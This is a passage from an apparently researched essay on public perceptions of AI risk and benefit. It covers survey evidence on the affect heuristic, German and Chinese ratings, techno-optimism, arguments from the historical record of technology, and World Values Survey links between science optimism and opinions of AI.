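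The evidence from Finucane's students is weaker on differences between people, such as whether optimists see less danger in AI than pessimists do. For each item, the researchers correlated risk and benefit ratings across students. Without a deadline, the correlations averaged only −0.12, and just two of the 23 were statistically significant. With a deadline, the average was −0.37, and the correlation for alcoholic drinks went from 0.07 to −0.71. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so any single figure is unreliable, but 19 of the 23 correlations became more negative, as predicted.

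The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit may also depend on how people think. Skagerlund and colleagues gave university students a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well someone catches an intuitive answer that is wrong, and found that the strength of the relation varied with this ability. This fits the idea that the relation comes from a mental shortcut, since people who check their first impressions should rely on it less.

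### Seventy-one statements about AI

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University have studied the relation between perceived usefulness and perceived risk for AI itself. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. Each read a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do within ten years, such as "AI improves our health" or "AI is misused by criminals". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

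The average statement scored +35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 for overall value, and only 16 of the 71 had a positive overall value. People who saw more risk in AI saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Statements rated as riskier were also rated as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.52. The correlation across people may be slightly overstated because each person rated only some of the statements, and someone who happened to get more of the grim ones would probably rate risk higher and benefit lower.

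The typical respondent finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes. It asked for 75 ratings of statements, plus answers on age, trust and attitudes to technology, which left less than eight seconds per rating. Finucane's students, under no time pressure, took 5.5 seconds to rate items that were often one word long. Gut feelings should influence quick answers most, and the Aachen team accepts that its method captures feelings more than careful thought. Many polls on AI work similarly.

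*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the German sample with 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany, recruited through professional contacts and author lists. The experts rated risk lower (+19) and usefulness higher (+15) than the public did, though their overall verdict was still slightly negative (−4). The two groups disagreed most about the overall value of AI that acts according to moral concepts, which the experts rated at +46 and the public at −14. They also disagreed about self-driving cars, which the experts rated at +50 and the public at +4.

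The researchers then asked how much risk and benefit each count towards the overall verdict. They used a regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best predicts one rating from others:

V = a + bR + cB

V is the overall value a person gives to AI, R is the perceived risk and B the perceived benefit, each averaged over the statements the person rated. The numbers b and c are the weights. For the public, b was −0.36 and c was 0.70. If two people see the same benefit and one of them rates the risk 10 points higher, the formula predicts that this person's overall rating will be 3.6 points lower. Ten extra points of benefit raise the prediction by 7. Risk therefore had about half the weight of benefit for the public, and about a third for the experts:

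| Comparison | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Weight of risk relative to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people, public | −0.36 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Between people, experts | −0.20 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Between statements, public | −0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Between statements, experts | −0.48 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The expert figure is imprecise because the group was small. With the benefit weight held fixed, the data are compatible with anything from about an eighth to a half. When the researchers ran the regression on the average ratings of the 71 statements instead, experts and the public gave risk nearly the same weight. The larger gap therefore holds only for differences between individuals, and is not evidence that experts dismiss the dangers of a particular application.

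### What a weight cannot show

The regression cannot show that people first judge the risk and the benefit and then combine them into a verdict, as the word "weight" suggests. Everyone gave all the ratings in one sitting, and the formula would fit just as well if the verdict came first and shaped the other two judgments, as the affect heuristic proposes. The question about overall value, which asked whether a development would be positive or negative, is itself close to a measure of affect.

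The correlations that Brauner and colleagues report allow a rough check of whether one overall feeling produces both ratings. If it does, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the product of their separate correlations with that feeling. Among the public, overall value correlated at −0.749 with risk and 0.869 with benefit. The product is −0.651, and the actual correlation between risk and benefit was −0.639. Among the experts, the product is −0.298 and the actual correlation was −0.295.

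If people formed their overall opinion of AI by weighing its risks against its benefits, then among people with the same opinion, those who saw more risk would tend to see more benefit too, since something had to make up for the risk. In these data they did not. This result does not settle whether the general feeling or the perceived risk came first, because a fear of AI that made people dislike it, and so doubt its benefits, would produce the same pattern. It does suggest that people who differ in how risky they find AI differ mainly in how they feel about it in general.

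The product and the actual correlation no longer match when the comparison is between statements. For the public, the product is −0.723 and the correlation was −0.524. Germans gave a similar overall value to self-driving cars (+4) and AI with a sense of humour (+10), but they rated the cars as risky (+36) and useful (+22), and AI with a sense of humour as harmless (−23) and slightly useless (−7). A general feeling about AI evidently did not stop them from judging each application on its merits.

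An optimist may see less danger than a pessimist in nearly every use of AI, yet both may still agree that AI in warfare is more dangerous than AI in elderly care.

### Weights in Germany and China

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared how 52 people from Germany and 60 from China rated the same 71 statements about AI. On average, the Chinese participants saw less risk (+4, against +18 for the Germans), more benefit (+22 against +7) and higher overall value (+20 against −12). In regressions predicting overall value, benefit had more weight than risk for the German group (0.72 and −0.34), while the two had almost equal weight for the Chinese group (0.48 and −0.46).

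The data are too weak to show that those weights reflect a cultural difference. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and most were young and highly educated. The regressions compare the 71 statements, each of which had only about a dozen ratings per country. As a result, the German group gave "AI increases social justice" a risk score of +83, against +28 in the large German sample. The differences between the two countries' weights are also less than twice their standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain them. When the researchers compared statements, the German public also gave more weight to risk than these German participants did.

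The two groups differed more clearly in the constant, a, which is the overall value the formula predicts for a statement people rate as neutral on both risk and usefulness. It was +10 points for the Chinese group and −10 for the German one. Chinese participants liked the AI scenarios more than their ratings of risk and benefit could explain. Brauner and colleagues suggest trust in government as one possible reason, though they did not measure it. People can therefore favour AI for reasons that don't depend on how dangerous or useful they think it is.

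### Excited and nervous at once

Many people are both keen on AI and worried about it, so their judgments of it can't all come from a single feeling that runs from bad to good. The polling company Ipsos asks separately whether AI products make people excited and whether they make them nervous. In some countries, so many people say yes to each question that a good part of the public must be saying yes to both.

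In the German ratings, the public also judged 29 of the 71 statements, on average, to be both risky and useful, including self-driving cars, medical diagnosis by AI, and AI that learns faster than humans. They judged only one, AI as a conversation partner in elderly care, to be both useful and safe. These averages can mislead, because a statement could appear both risky and useful even if half the respondents saw only the risk and the other half only the use.

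The correlation between perceived risk and benefit across people better shows how common mixed views are. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.64 means that about 14% of people see both more risk and more benefit in AI than the average person does. The figure would be 25% with no correlation, and it is about 20% with the experts' correlation of −0.30. So the inverse relation makes mixed views less common but doesn't come close to eliminating them.

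People who rate both the risks and the benefits of AI as high may be evidence against the affect heuristic, depending on how strictly one interprets it. Finucane and colleagues described people as consulting a pool of positive and negative associations, which allows for mixed feelings. But they also held that people judge by one overall impression. Someone who is both very excited and very nervous would then have a lukewarm impression and should give middling ratings for both risk and benefit. Those who rate both as high seem to judge risk and benefit separately. If they tolerate AI, it must be because they see the danger and think it is worth the risk.

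Mixed feelings also make a poll's wording and question order matter more. Someone who feels both hope and alarm can truthfully report either, depending on which question comes first.

### Reasons for rejecting a warning

The other difficult case is people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a public statement by AI scientists and company heads, which said that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The survey asked people who disagreed to explain why.

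Most people who rejected the warning said that other problems deserved priority or that they did not believe AI could cause extinction. Few said that AI is safe or that people will keep it under control, though many would probably have said so if they had rejected the warning because they felt good about AI.

The first of these answers is a poor measure of how dangerous people find AI, because the statement is about AI's importance relative to other threats. Someone who disagrees with it may think AI could kill everyone and still put climate change first, perhaps because the harm from climate change seems more certain or nearer.

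Disbelief is closer to a judgment of risk, but it concerns the chance of one event rather than AI's general merits. In the German survey, the public rated the personal risk of "AI destroys humanity" at +42, lower than the +58 for AI that decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals. Extinction is worse than losing a job, so many respondents must have rated its risk lower because they did not expect it to happen. The public rated the destruction of humanity as unlikely (−20), and the experts rated it as very unlikely (−76).

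The affect heuristic is hard to test by asking people for their reasons, because it may work without their noticing, so their answers cannot rule it out. A person who likes AI may find stories of catastrophe far-fetched for that reason, and sincerely report only the disbelief. A better test would randomly assign people to read about AI's benefits and then measure whether extinction seemed less likely to them. Efendic and colleagues ran a similar test with nuclear power, measuring its perceived risks in general.

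People's stated reasons still help show what could change their minds. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction may reconsider after a vivid demonstration of a dangerous capability, but someone who puts other problems first may find the demonstration convincing and still want the money spent elsewhere. The 2023 answers may also be dated, because AI systems have since become far more capable and a scenario that sounded like science fiction then may sound less so now.

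## What it means to expect progress from technology

People who like a technology tend to consider it safer than people who dislike it do. Techno-optimists also hold beliefs about technology that they can state and defend, but only some of these beliefs are reasons not to regulate AI.

### Three beliefs under one word

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), defines techno-optimism as the stance that good wins out over bad and that technology is a large part of the reason. By a stance he means beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time. The strongest techno-optimists think good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and that technology is enough to bring this about. The weakest think only that good might narrowly prevail, with technology as one important cause among several.

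By this definition, someone who thinks that vaccines and electricity have made life far better, but that suffering still outweighs happiness, is not a techno-optimist. Danaher considered a looser definition, which requires only that technology improve things, and rejected it partly because trivial improvements would count. An extra ice cream every week would make a bad world slightly better without giving anyone grounds for optimism. But the looser definition fits polls better, because pollsters usually ask whether technology makes life better or worse, as the World Values Survey does in its question about science and technology, and rarely ask whether good outweighs bad.

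Even in the looser sense, the word covers three beliefs that people can hold separately, and techno-pessimism divides in the same way:

| Belief about | Techno-optimist | Techno-pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| The past | Technology has made life better | Technology has made life worse |
| The future | Technology will go on making life better | Technology will make life worse |
| Steering | It will do so even if nobody deliberately steers it | It will do so however hard people try to steer it |

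Of the optimist's beliefs about technology, only the one about steering it is a direct reason to oppose precaution. Someone who thinks technology has made life better may give safety inspectors part of the credit, and someone who expects further improvement may be assuming that inspections will continue.

A pessimist who believes that no rule can make AI safe may also see little point in asking for regulation, and may instead want AI stopped altogether or give up. Theusch, the truck driver who said he could do nothing to control it, sounds a little like this, though he was talking about himself rather than governments.

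Many people hold neither view about steering and think the outcome depends on what people do. Danaher agrees. He argues that the strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible because they require knowledge of the future that nobody has. He defends a modest form, which holds that people can choose good goals and build institutions that direct technology towards them, and that believing this makes them more likely to try. He counts legal and regulatory bodies, along with markets, democracies and science, among the institutions that decide which ideas get built. An optimist of this kind therefore has a reason to want good regulators.

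### An investor and a scientist

Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, came close to holding all three optimistic beliefs in his October 2023 manifesto. He wrote that the machine of markets and innovation "spirals continuously upward" and that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths (Fortune, 2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his list of bad ideas, which includes existential risk, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle, the rule that protection against a serious threat should not wait for full proof of harm. According to Axios, he would have had a powerful argument about the dangers of slowing down if he had left out the list.

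In the summary of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) make the milder argument that technology can be a force for growth and abundance. This is a much weaker claim than the manifesto's upward spiral that never ends, and almost anyone could agree with it, including people who want AI tightly regulated.

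Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and then began to doubt that this was wise, shares much of Andreessen's hope but rejects his view of steering. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover such recipes one day, and that AI far more capable than humans would speed this up. He compares optimists who deny the danger to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. A wise optimist, in his sense, accepts the danger and works to increase the supply of safety, including kinds that companies have no short-term commercial reason to provide.

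A survey question about whether technology makes life better would probably put Andreessen and Nielsen in the same group.

### Trust and personal hope

Trust in institutions is easy to mistake for techno-optimism. In *Risk and Safety*, Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky report that political identity and trust in institutions appeared to be the strongest predictors of how people perceive risk. Knowing about a technology's hazards did not determine how dangerous people thought it was.

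People can be optimistic about a technology without trusting those who make it. The woman YouGov interviewed believed in AI but did not want its makers to set their own limits. Trust and optimism can also lead people to give the same answer in a poll. Suppose two men are unworried about a nuclear power station, one because he trusts the inspectors and the other because he thinks reactors hardly need inspecting. If a newspaper revealed that the inspectors had been faking their reports, only the first man would lose his reason for calm.

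The other attitude is hope for oneself. Danaher separates personal optimism, the view that things go well for me, from impersonal optimism, the view that they go well in general, and notes that people can hold either without the other. A truck driver might expect self-driving trucks to prevent thousands of deaths but put him out of work. An investor might expect to get rich from an AI system that she thinks will make the world worse. Asking people about AI's effects on society as a whole will therefore not show whether they tolerate it because they expect to gain personally.

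### When a country expects progress

Governments also act on expectations about technology, which may differ from those of citizens. Scholars of science and politics call shared visions of this kind sociotechnical imaginaries. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling describe them as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on new science and technology. An official can carry out such a vision through budgets, licences and school textbooks without feeling especially hopeful.

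In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that had to be contained. In South Korea, the dominant vision was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practices. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions help explain why the two countries responded so differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement.

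South Korea was under authoritarian rule when both accidents happened, in 1979 and 1986, so its response may be due as much to the lack of open opposition as to any vision of development. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these explanations. But South Korea's commitment to nuclear power outlasted authoritarian rule. Park and Sovacool, in *The contested politics of the Asian atom*, describe its support as unwavering even after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

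A national vision of the future can also leave people out. Between 2003 and 2005, residents of Buan, a rural town in south-western South Korea, were divided over a plan to put a nuclear waste repository there, and many protested. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, a study of what residents, activists and nuclear experts said about the dispute, found that local people had been excluded from decisions on nuclear policy and that their own ideas of a good future had remained marginal.

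A government may regulate AI lightly because its ministries expect AI to make the country rich, whatever the public thinks. An outsider who saw only the light regulation could easily conclude that the public was optimistic and that its optimism had shaped the policy, even though the public had played no part in the decision.

### The argument from the record

The belief that progress needs no steering usually rests on history. The argument runs like this:

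1. Past technologies were beneficial on balance.
2. AI is like them in the ways that matter.
3. So society can bear AI's risks until harm appears, and deal with the harm then.

Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) gives a careful version of this argument for technology in general. Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to prevent harm before it happens, with resilience, in which many people try things, make mistakes and learn to recover from them. He thought resilience was usually better. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), the sociologist James Short's review of this and several other books, quotes the part of the argument that relies on history: society keeps getting safer although people keep introducing new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers.

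### Was the record good, and who made it so?

Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that annual deaths from pneumonia and influenza in the United States fell from 184 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 22 in 2003, and that infant mortality fell from 140 to 7 per 1,000 births over about the same period. Deaths from cancer rose, mainly because more people lived long enough to get it.

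In Danaher's account, the optimist's first premise needs, besides the facts, a standard of value, a judgment that the facts meet that standard, and evidence that technology was responsible. Critics have attacked each of these. Some say that rising incomes do not make life good, or that people get used to every improvement and want more. Danaher replies that getting used to a new car may reduce the pleasure it gives, but getting used to a longer life or a cured disease does not make either worth less.

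Whether technology has brought progress also depends on whose lives are counted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), thinks the cumulative effect of inventions on humanity has been overwhelmingly positive. But he notes that European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and that factory farming makes the effect on animals harder to judge.

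The most serious objection is that technology may have become safe largely because people regulated it, in which case the record supports regulation. Nielsen's example of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, shows both how markets can make a technology safer and where they stop doing so. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers solved that problem without a treaty by switching to CFCs. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand this. Governments then agreed on the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which required a worldwide switch to other chemicals. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support the change, partly because it had been looking for substitutes for more than a decade and stood to sell them.

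A leaking refrigerator could kill its owner, so buyers had a reason to want a safer one, but nobody chose a refrigerator by its effect on the ozone layer. Nielsen makes the same point about the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed early on, sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the failures and built safer jets. He thinks markets supply safety well when a product harms the customer quickly and visibly, and badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people.

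Short made a related objection to Wildavsky, that many seemingly new hazards were only newly discovered, often through public health monitoring that governments had set up in advance. Some of the safety that Wildavsky credited to trial and error may therefore have come from the anticipation he distrusted.

The CFC case shows that "technology has been good for us" and "technology has been good for us when left alone" are different claims. The usual statistics on life expectancy support only the first. Wildavsky could rightly reply that a few successful treaties do not show that regulation helped on average, and the CFC case does not measure how much of the modern gain in safety came from rules.

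### What the record cannot contain

A second objection is that the record is a biased sample, because people who judge technology by looking around them see what is still in use. Asbestos insulation, leaded petrol and CFCs have largely disappeared because they did so much damage. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, uses them as examples of inventions whose makers meant well, whose benefits seemed too large to question, and which had millions of victims.

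Disasters that could end a civilisation are a harder case, because a short record provides little evidence about rare events. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but that record cannot rule out a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. At that rate, 81 years would still pass without one 44% of the time (0.99^81). Even at 3.6% a year, this would happen about one time in 20. A 1% yearly chance means a 63% chance of at least one nuclear war in a century.

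Experts who look for other evidence, such as near misses, disagree widely about how likely nuclear war was, even though they all know that none happened. Bostrom cites one estimate that puts the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union avoiding nuclear war below 50%. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the chance of nuclear war had always been very low.

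The record is even less informative about disasters that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to write them down. Imagine 1,000 civilisations, each with a 5% chance of destroying itself every year for 81 years. About 16 survive. Historians in all 16 find that no technology has ever destroyed their civilisation, as historians in a safe one would. Philosophers disagree about how much reassurance survivors can take from this. Safe civilisations are more likely to survive, so a survivor has some reason to think hers was safe, but she cannot treat its clean record as she would treat a safe driver's.

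Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, which he attributes to luck rather than care. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through metal held between two sheets of glass. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that in advance. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

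*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum discussion of Bostrom's idea, includes a good reply that continuing to invent need not end in disaster, because some inventions make later ones less dangerous. For example, a century of medical advances has lowered the risk that a man-made germ would cause a global pandemic. The reply depends on defences arriving before the weapons they are meant to stop, so someone has to steer technology to make sure they do.

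### Is AI like earlier technologies?

Wildavsky named several conditions under which trial and error works. He wanted societies to try unfamiliar things on a small scale. He recommended backups and competing suppliers because they spread risk, as long as one part can fail without its backup failing too. He also accepted that a society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, though Short reports that he thought anticipation was better only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it.

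AI meets these conditions in some uses and not in others. Software that reads X-rays resembles earlier medical devices, because a hospital can test it on a few hundred patients, compare it with a radiologist and switch it off. A single model that millions of people and companies rely on is different, because a flaw in it appears everywhere at once, and a backup that runs on the same model has the same flaw. Danaher adds that AI may not be best thought of as a tool, since some AI systems replace human decisions instead of serving them.

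Speed may matter more than any of this. Nielsen argues that AI more capable than humans would find new dangers far faster, while societies would still build defences only as fast as their laws and institutions could change. Fire safety shows how large such defences can be. In 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire-safe materials, inspections and alarms, under codes that many people dislike. These measures made the places where people light matches safer, rather than the matches themselves, and they took a long time to put in place.

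The record of earlier technologies is a good guide to AI only if AI's failures are small at first, visible, and reversible. A general resemblance between AI and electricity does not establish any of these. There is still some reason to doubt that AI is unlike earlier technologies. People have often believed this about the newest technology, and AI companies profit from the idea that their product is uniquely powerful.

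### False alarms and the cost of waiting

Defenders of resilience reply that people who sound alarms also have a poor record. Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that many recent fears concern tiny risks. By their figures, an American is less likely to die of cancer from chlorinated tap water than to be killed by lightning, and pesticides in food do even less harm, if any.

They weaken this argument by also holding that existing measures of the risk from low doses of industrial chemicals are worthless, because statistical models that fit the data equally well give estimates that differ by factors of thousands. If so, nobody has shown whether the risks are large or tiny.

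False alarms are also difficult to count because some come to nothing only because people act on them, as with the ozone layer, and others are shown to be false only because somebody checks. In 1946, physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life, and concluded that it could not. Nielsen compares this with the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. Scientists of similar ability made both calculations, and they could not have known beforehand which one was wrong.

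The cost of delay is a stronger reply. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will cost lives could well be true, since medicines that arrive a year late do not save the people who died that year. Whether the delay is worth it depends on three numbers. Let D be the lives that a year's delay would cost, N the number of people whom an AI catastrophe would kill, and Δp the amount by which a year's delay would lower the chance of that catastrophe. Counting only lives, the delay is worth it if

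Δp × N > D

Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Then a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, the delay has to lower the chance by more than 1 in 800.

The more useful disagreement is over what a delay would achieve. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI can still favour delay, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still oppose it if the extra year would achieve nothing. The calculation applies only to rules that cause delay. Requiring a company to report accidents takes hardly any time, so the lives lost to slower medicine are no argument against it.

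### The same test for pessimism

Pessimists also argue from history. They say that earlier inventions did terrible harm that nobody foresaw and that AI is like them, so nobody should build it until its makers have proved it safe.

A list of technological disasters is a biased sample. Asbestos and leaded petrol are famous because they went wrong, and such a list leaves out the many inventions that did not. It also leaves out people harmed because inventions arrived late or not at all. Nobody can name the people who would have lived if some vaccine had arrived ten years earlier, just as nobody can identify the catastrophes that nearly happened.

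If AI is unlike any earlier technology, then asbestos is not a useful precedent for it. A pessimist who does cite past harms has to accept that past successes in controlling them are also relevant. Nielsen, who was deeply pessimistic for a time, notes that violence between individuals declined over the past four centuries even as science increased each person's power to do damage. He attributes the decline to better institutions and growing cooperation, and does not assume that it will continue.

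Most things also cannot be proven safe before they are used. Wildavsky called the demand for such proof "trial without error." He argued that people learn how a technology fails largely by using it, so a society that allowed no errors would learn little and keep its old dangers. More generally, Danaher thinks that neither optimists nor pessimists about the future can fully justify their position without reliable probabilities.

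Even so, ignorance does not make being too cautious as bad a mistake as not being cautious enough. A government can lift rules that prove too strict, but nobody can undo an extinction. Caution can also do irreversible harm, since people may die waiting for a cure. The fact that rules can be lifted is therefore a strong reason for caution about AI that might kill everyone, but a weak one when the feared harm is about as large as the benefit given up, as with software that sorts job applications.

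## Belief in science, cultural worldviews and opinions of AI

Surveys can measure whether people treat the record of earlier technologies as a guide to AI, though whether it is a good guide is debatable. If people do treat it as one, those who think science and technology have improved the world should also think better of AI. This begins the chain's second link, from expecting progress to forming an opinion of AI. Other researchers have explored a rival idea, that people judge a technology by whether it suits the kind of society they want to live in.

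### Science optimism in 24 countries

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their beliefs for over 40 years. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses the answers available by April 2026 from its eighth wave, which cover 40,960 people in 24 countries. One question asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who gave a view, 57% chose good. Another 4,730 said they had not heard of AI, and most of the rest said they did not know.

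The survey measures science optimism with a single question, which asks whether science and technology make the world better or worse off. To see how well this and other answers predict opinions of AI, Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model on 287 items from the survey and tested it on people whose answers were not used in training. They left out anything that would identify a person's country, language or political party.

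The researchers scored the model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that, given one random person who thinks AI is good for humanity and one who thinks it is bad, the model rates the first as more likely to favour AI. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. This model scored 0.769, which fell to 0.747 without the question on science optimism.

Removing the science question lowered the model's score by .022, about 8% of its advantage over guessing. This drop reflects only what the question contributes beyond the more than 280 other items, which overlap with it and can partly make up for its absence. For example, someone with a university degree who trusts experts is probably also keen on science, so the model can use the degree and the trust to predict the answer to the science question. Removing all the other questions about science and technology as well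 lowered the score by just another .001.

Of all the answers, science optimism moved the model's predictions most, by a wide margin. People were also more likely to favour AI if they were comfortable with experts making decisions, had been to university, used email or were open to immigration. Confidence in social media was associated with a favourable view of AI, while confidence in government was sometimes associated with a less favourable one after the model controlled for the other factors.

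A single model of all 24 countries could hide differences between them, so Flanders and Nungsari also built ten separate models for each country, each on a different random split of the data. Science optimism was among the ten strongest predictors at least once in every country. This alone is weak evidence, because the lists were unstable, and two of them typically shared only about four predictors. The stronger evidence is that science optimism made the top ten in at least half the runs in 20 countries. Gender, the next most consistent predictor, did so in five.

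### Four countries where the link disappears

Flanders and Nungsari then sorted the countries into three groups by their people's values and social position, without using the question about AI. Within each group, they estimated how much more likely people are to favour AI if their science optimism is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher. They compared people in the same country who are alike on ten other measures, such as religious outlook, trust in institutions, and education and wealth.

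| Group | Countries | Favourable, among people with a view | One standard deviation more science optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | +14.3 points |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | +8.0 points |
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | No clear effect |

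People in the four religious-traditional countries are less optimistic about science than people elsewhere, but they have the most favorable opinions of AI. The estimate for science optimism in these countries is slightly negative, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

This is a serious exception to reading a country's enthusiasm for AI as faith in progress, since most of the enthusiasm in Bangladesh or Egypt must come from something else. Science optimism was still among the top ten predictors at least once in each of these countries, but a high rank shows only that an answer improves the model's predictions. The link may run in either direction or differ between groups of people. The claim that expecting progress improves people's view of AI therefore has good support in secular countries, some in the mixed group, and none in these four.

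Another test supports this. Models trained on 23 countries and used to predict opinions in the one left out scored .654 on average, but below .55 in each of the same four countries. The factors associated with a good opinion of AI in Canada or Peru are almost no help in predicting who has one in Morocco.

Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people may welcome AI either because they trust their government to run it well or because they distrust officials and hope a machine will be fairer. A survey cannot tell these two groups apart unless it asks what people think AI would replace, and the groups would want very different rules.

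The finding that the four religious-traditional countries view AI most favourably is less secure than the finding of no link. Among people who either had a view of AI or had not heard of it, about 17% had not heard of it in the religious-traditional countries, compared with about 6% in the secular ones. If everyone who had not heard of AI would have disliked it, the favourable share would fall to about 54% in the religious-traditional countries and 57% in the secular ones, reversing the order. That assumption is extreme, but people in poor countries who have heard of AI are probably better educated than those who have not, and more educated people tend to view AI more favourably.

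The exception might also have gone unnoticed for a long time because of which countries researchers study. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 28% covered the United States, which belongs to the group where science optimism matters most. Germany and Britain followed with under 10% each.

### What a verdict on humanity leaves out

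The World Values Survey (2025) data are provisional. This wave aims to cover more than 80 countries, and the first 24 may not be typical of the rest. Nobody has tested whether "good for humanity" means the same thing in every translation. Flanders and Nungsari describe their analysis as exploratory, and the details of their groupings changed when they varied the method, but the link with science optimism held in every such check.

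They make no claim about cause. Opinions of AI could influence belief in science, because AI is now the most visible product of science for many people, and someone impressed by a chatbot may conclude that technology is improving the world.

More importantly for tolerance, asking whether AI is good or bad for humanity does not measure how dangerous people think AI is or how strictly they want it regulated. A person could answer "good" by either of the two routes from optimism to tolerance and still want strict regulation. The result therefore supports a link between expecting progress and overall opinion of AI, which is only one step toward tolerating its risks.

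The way people answer surveys may also have inflated the link between the two answers. The question on science is number 118 and the one on AI is number 121, so if interviewers asked them in that order, only two questions came between them. Someone who had just said that science makes the world better might have felt some pressure to be consistent about AI. Respondents who were in a cheerful mood, or who were inclined to agree with anything that sounds positive, would also tend to answer both questions the same way.

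The closeness of the questions cannot fully explain the link, because the same questionnaire produced a strong link in one group of countries and none in another. It could still have strengthened the link by a few points wherever one exists, and Flanders and Nungsari do not estimate by how much. Interviewers could easily measure this by asking a random half of respondents about AI first and checking whether the link is smaller in that half, and by how much.

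### Dangers that suit a way of life

Mary Douglas, the anthropologist who founded cultural theory, had studied why societies treat certain foods and acts as polluting. In 1982 she and Aaron Wildavsky, the advocate of trial and error, argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, so people have to select which ones to worry about, and they select those that help to defend their way of life.

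Douglas classified ways of life by two features: how strongly people feel bound to a group, and how far fixed ranks and rules govern what they may do. This gives four types:

| | Few fixed ranks and rules | Many fixed ranks and rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak ties to a group** | Individualist: people should make their own deals | Fatalist: others decide, and objecting is pointless |
| **Strong ties to a group** | Egalitarian: members should be equals | Hierarchist: everyone has a proper place |

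An egalitarian who resents big companies will readily believe that their products are poisonous, while an individualist who admires enterprise will find this hard to believe. Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, talks rather like a fatalist, at least about AI.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues turned the theory into a psychological one called cultural cognition. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* gives its main claim as the idea that cultural values are "cognitively prior to facts" in public disputes over risk. People find it easier to believe that conduct they admire benefits society than that it harms it, so they fit their factual beliefs to their values.

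Kahan and his colleagues place each person on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian, which means putting the claims of the group first. Douglas's scheme classed people with many ranks and weak ties as fatalists. Kahan's has no fatalists and calls this group "hierarchical individualists", who are typically comfortable with business and sceptical about its dangers. Researchers also disagree about whether an individual can have a culture. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on public discussion of ChatGPT, notes that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede held that researchers should measure culture only in whole societies.

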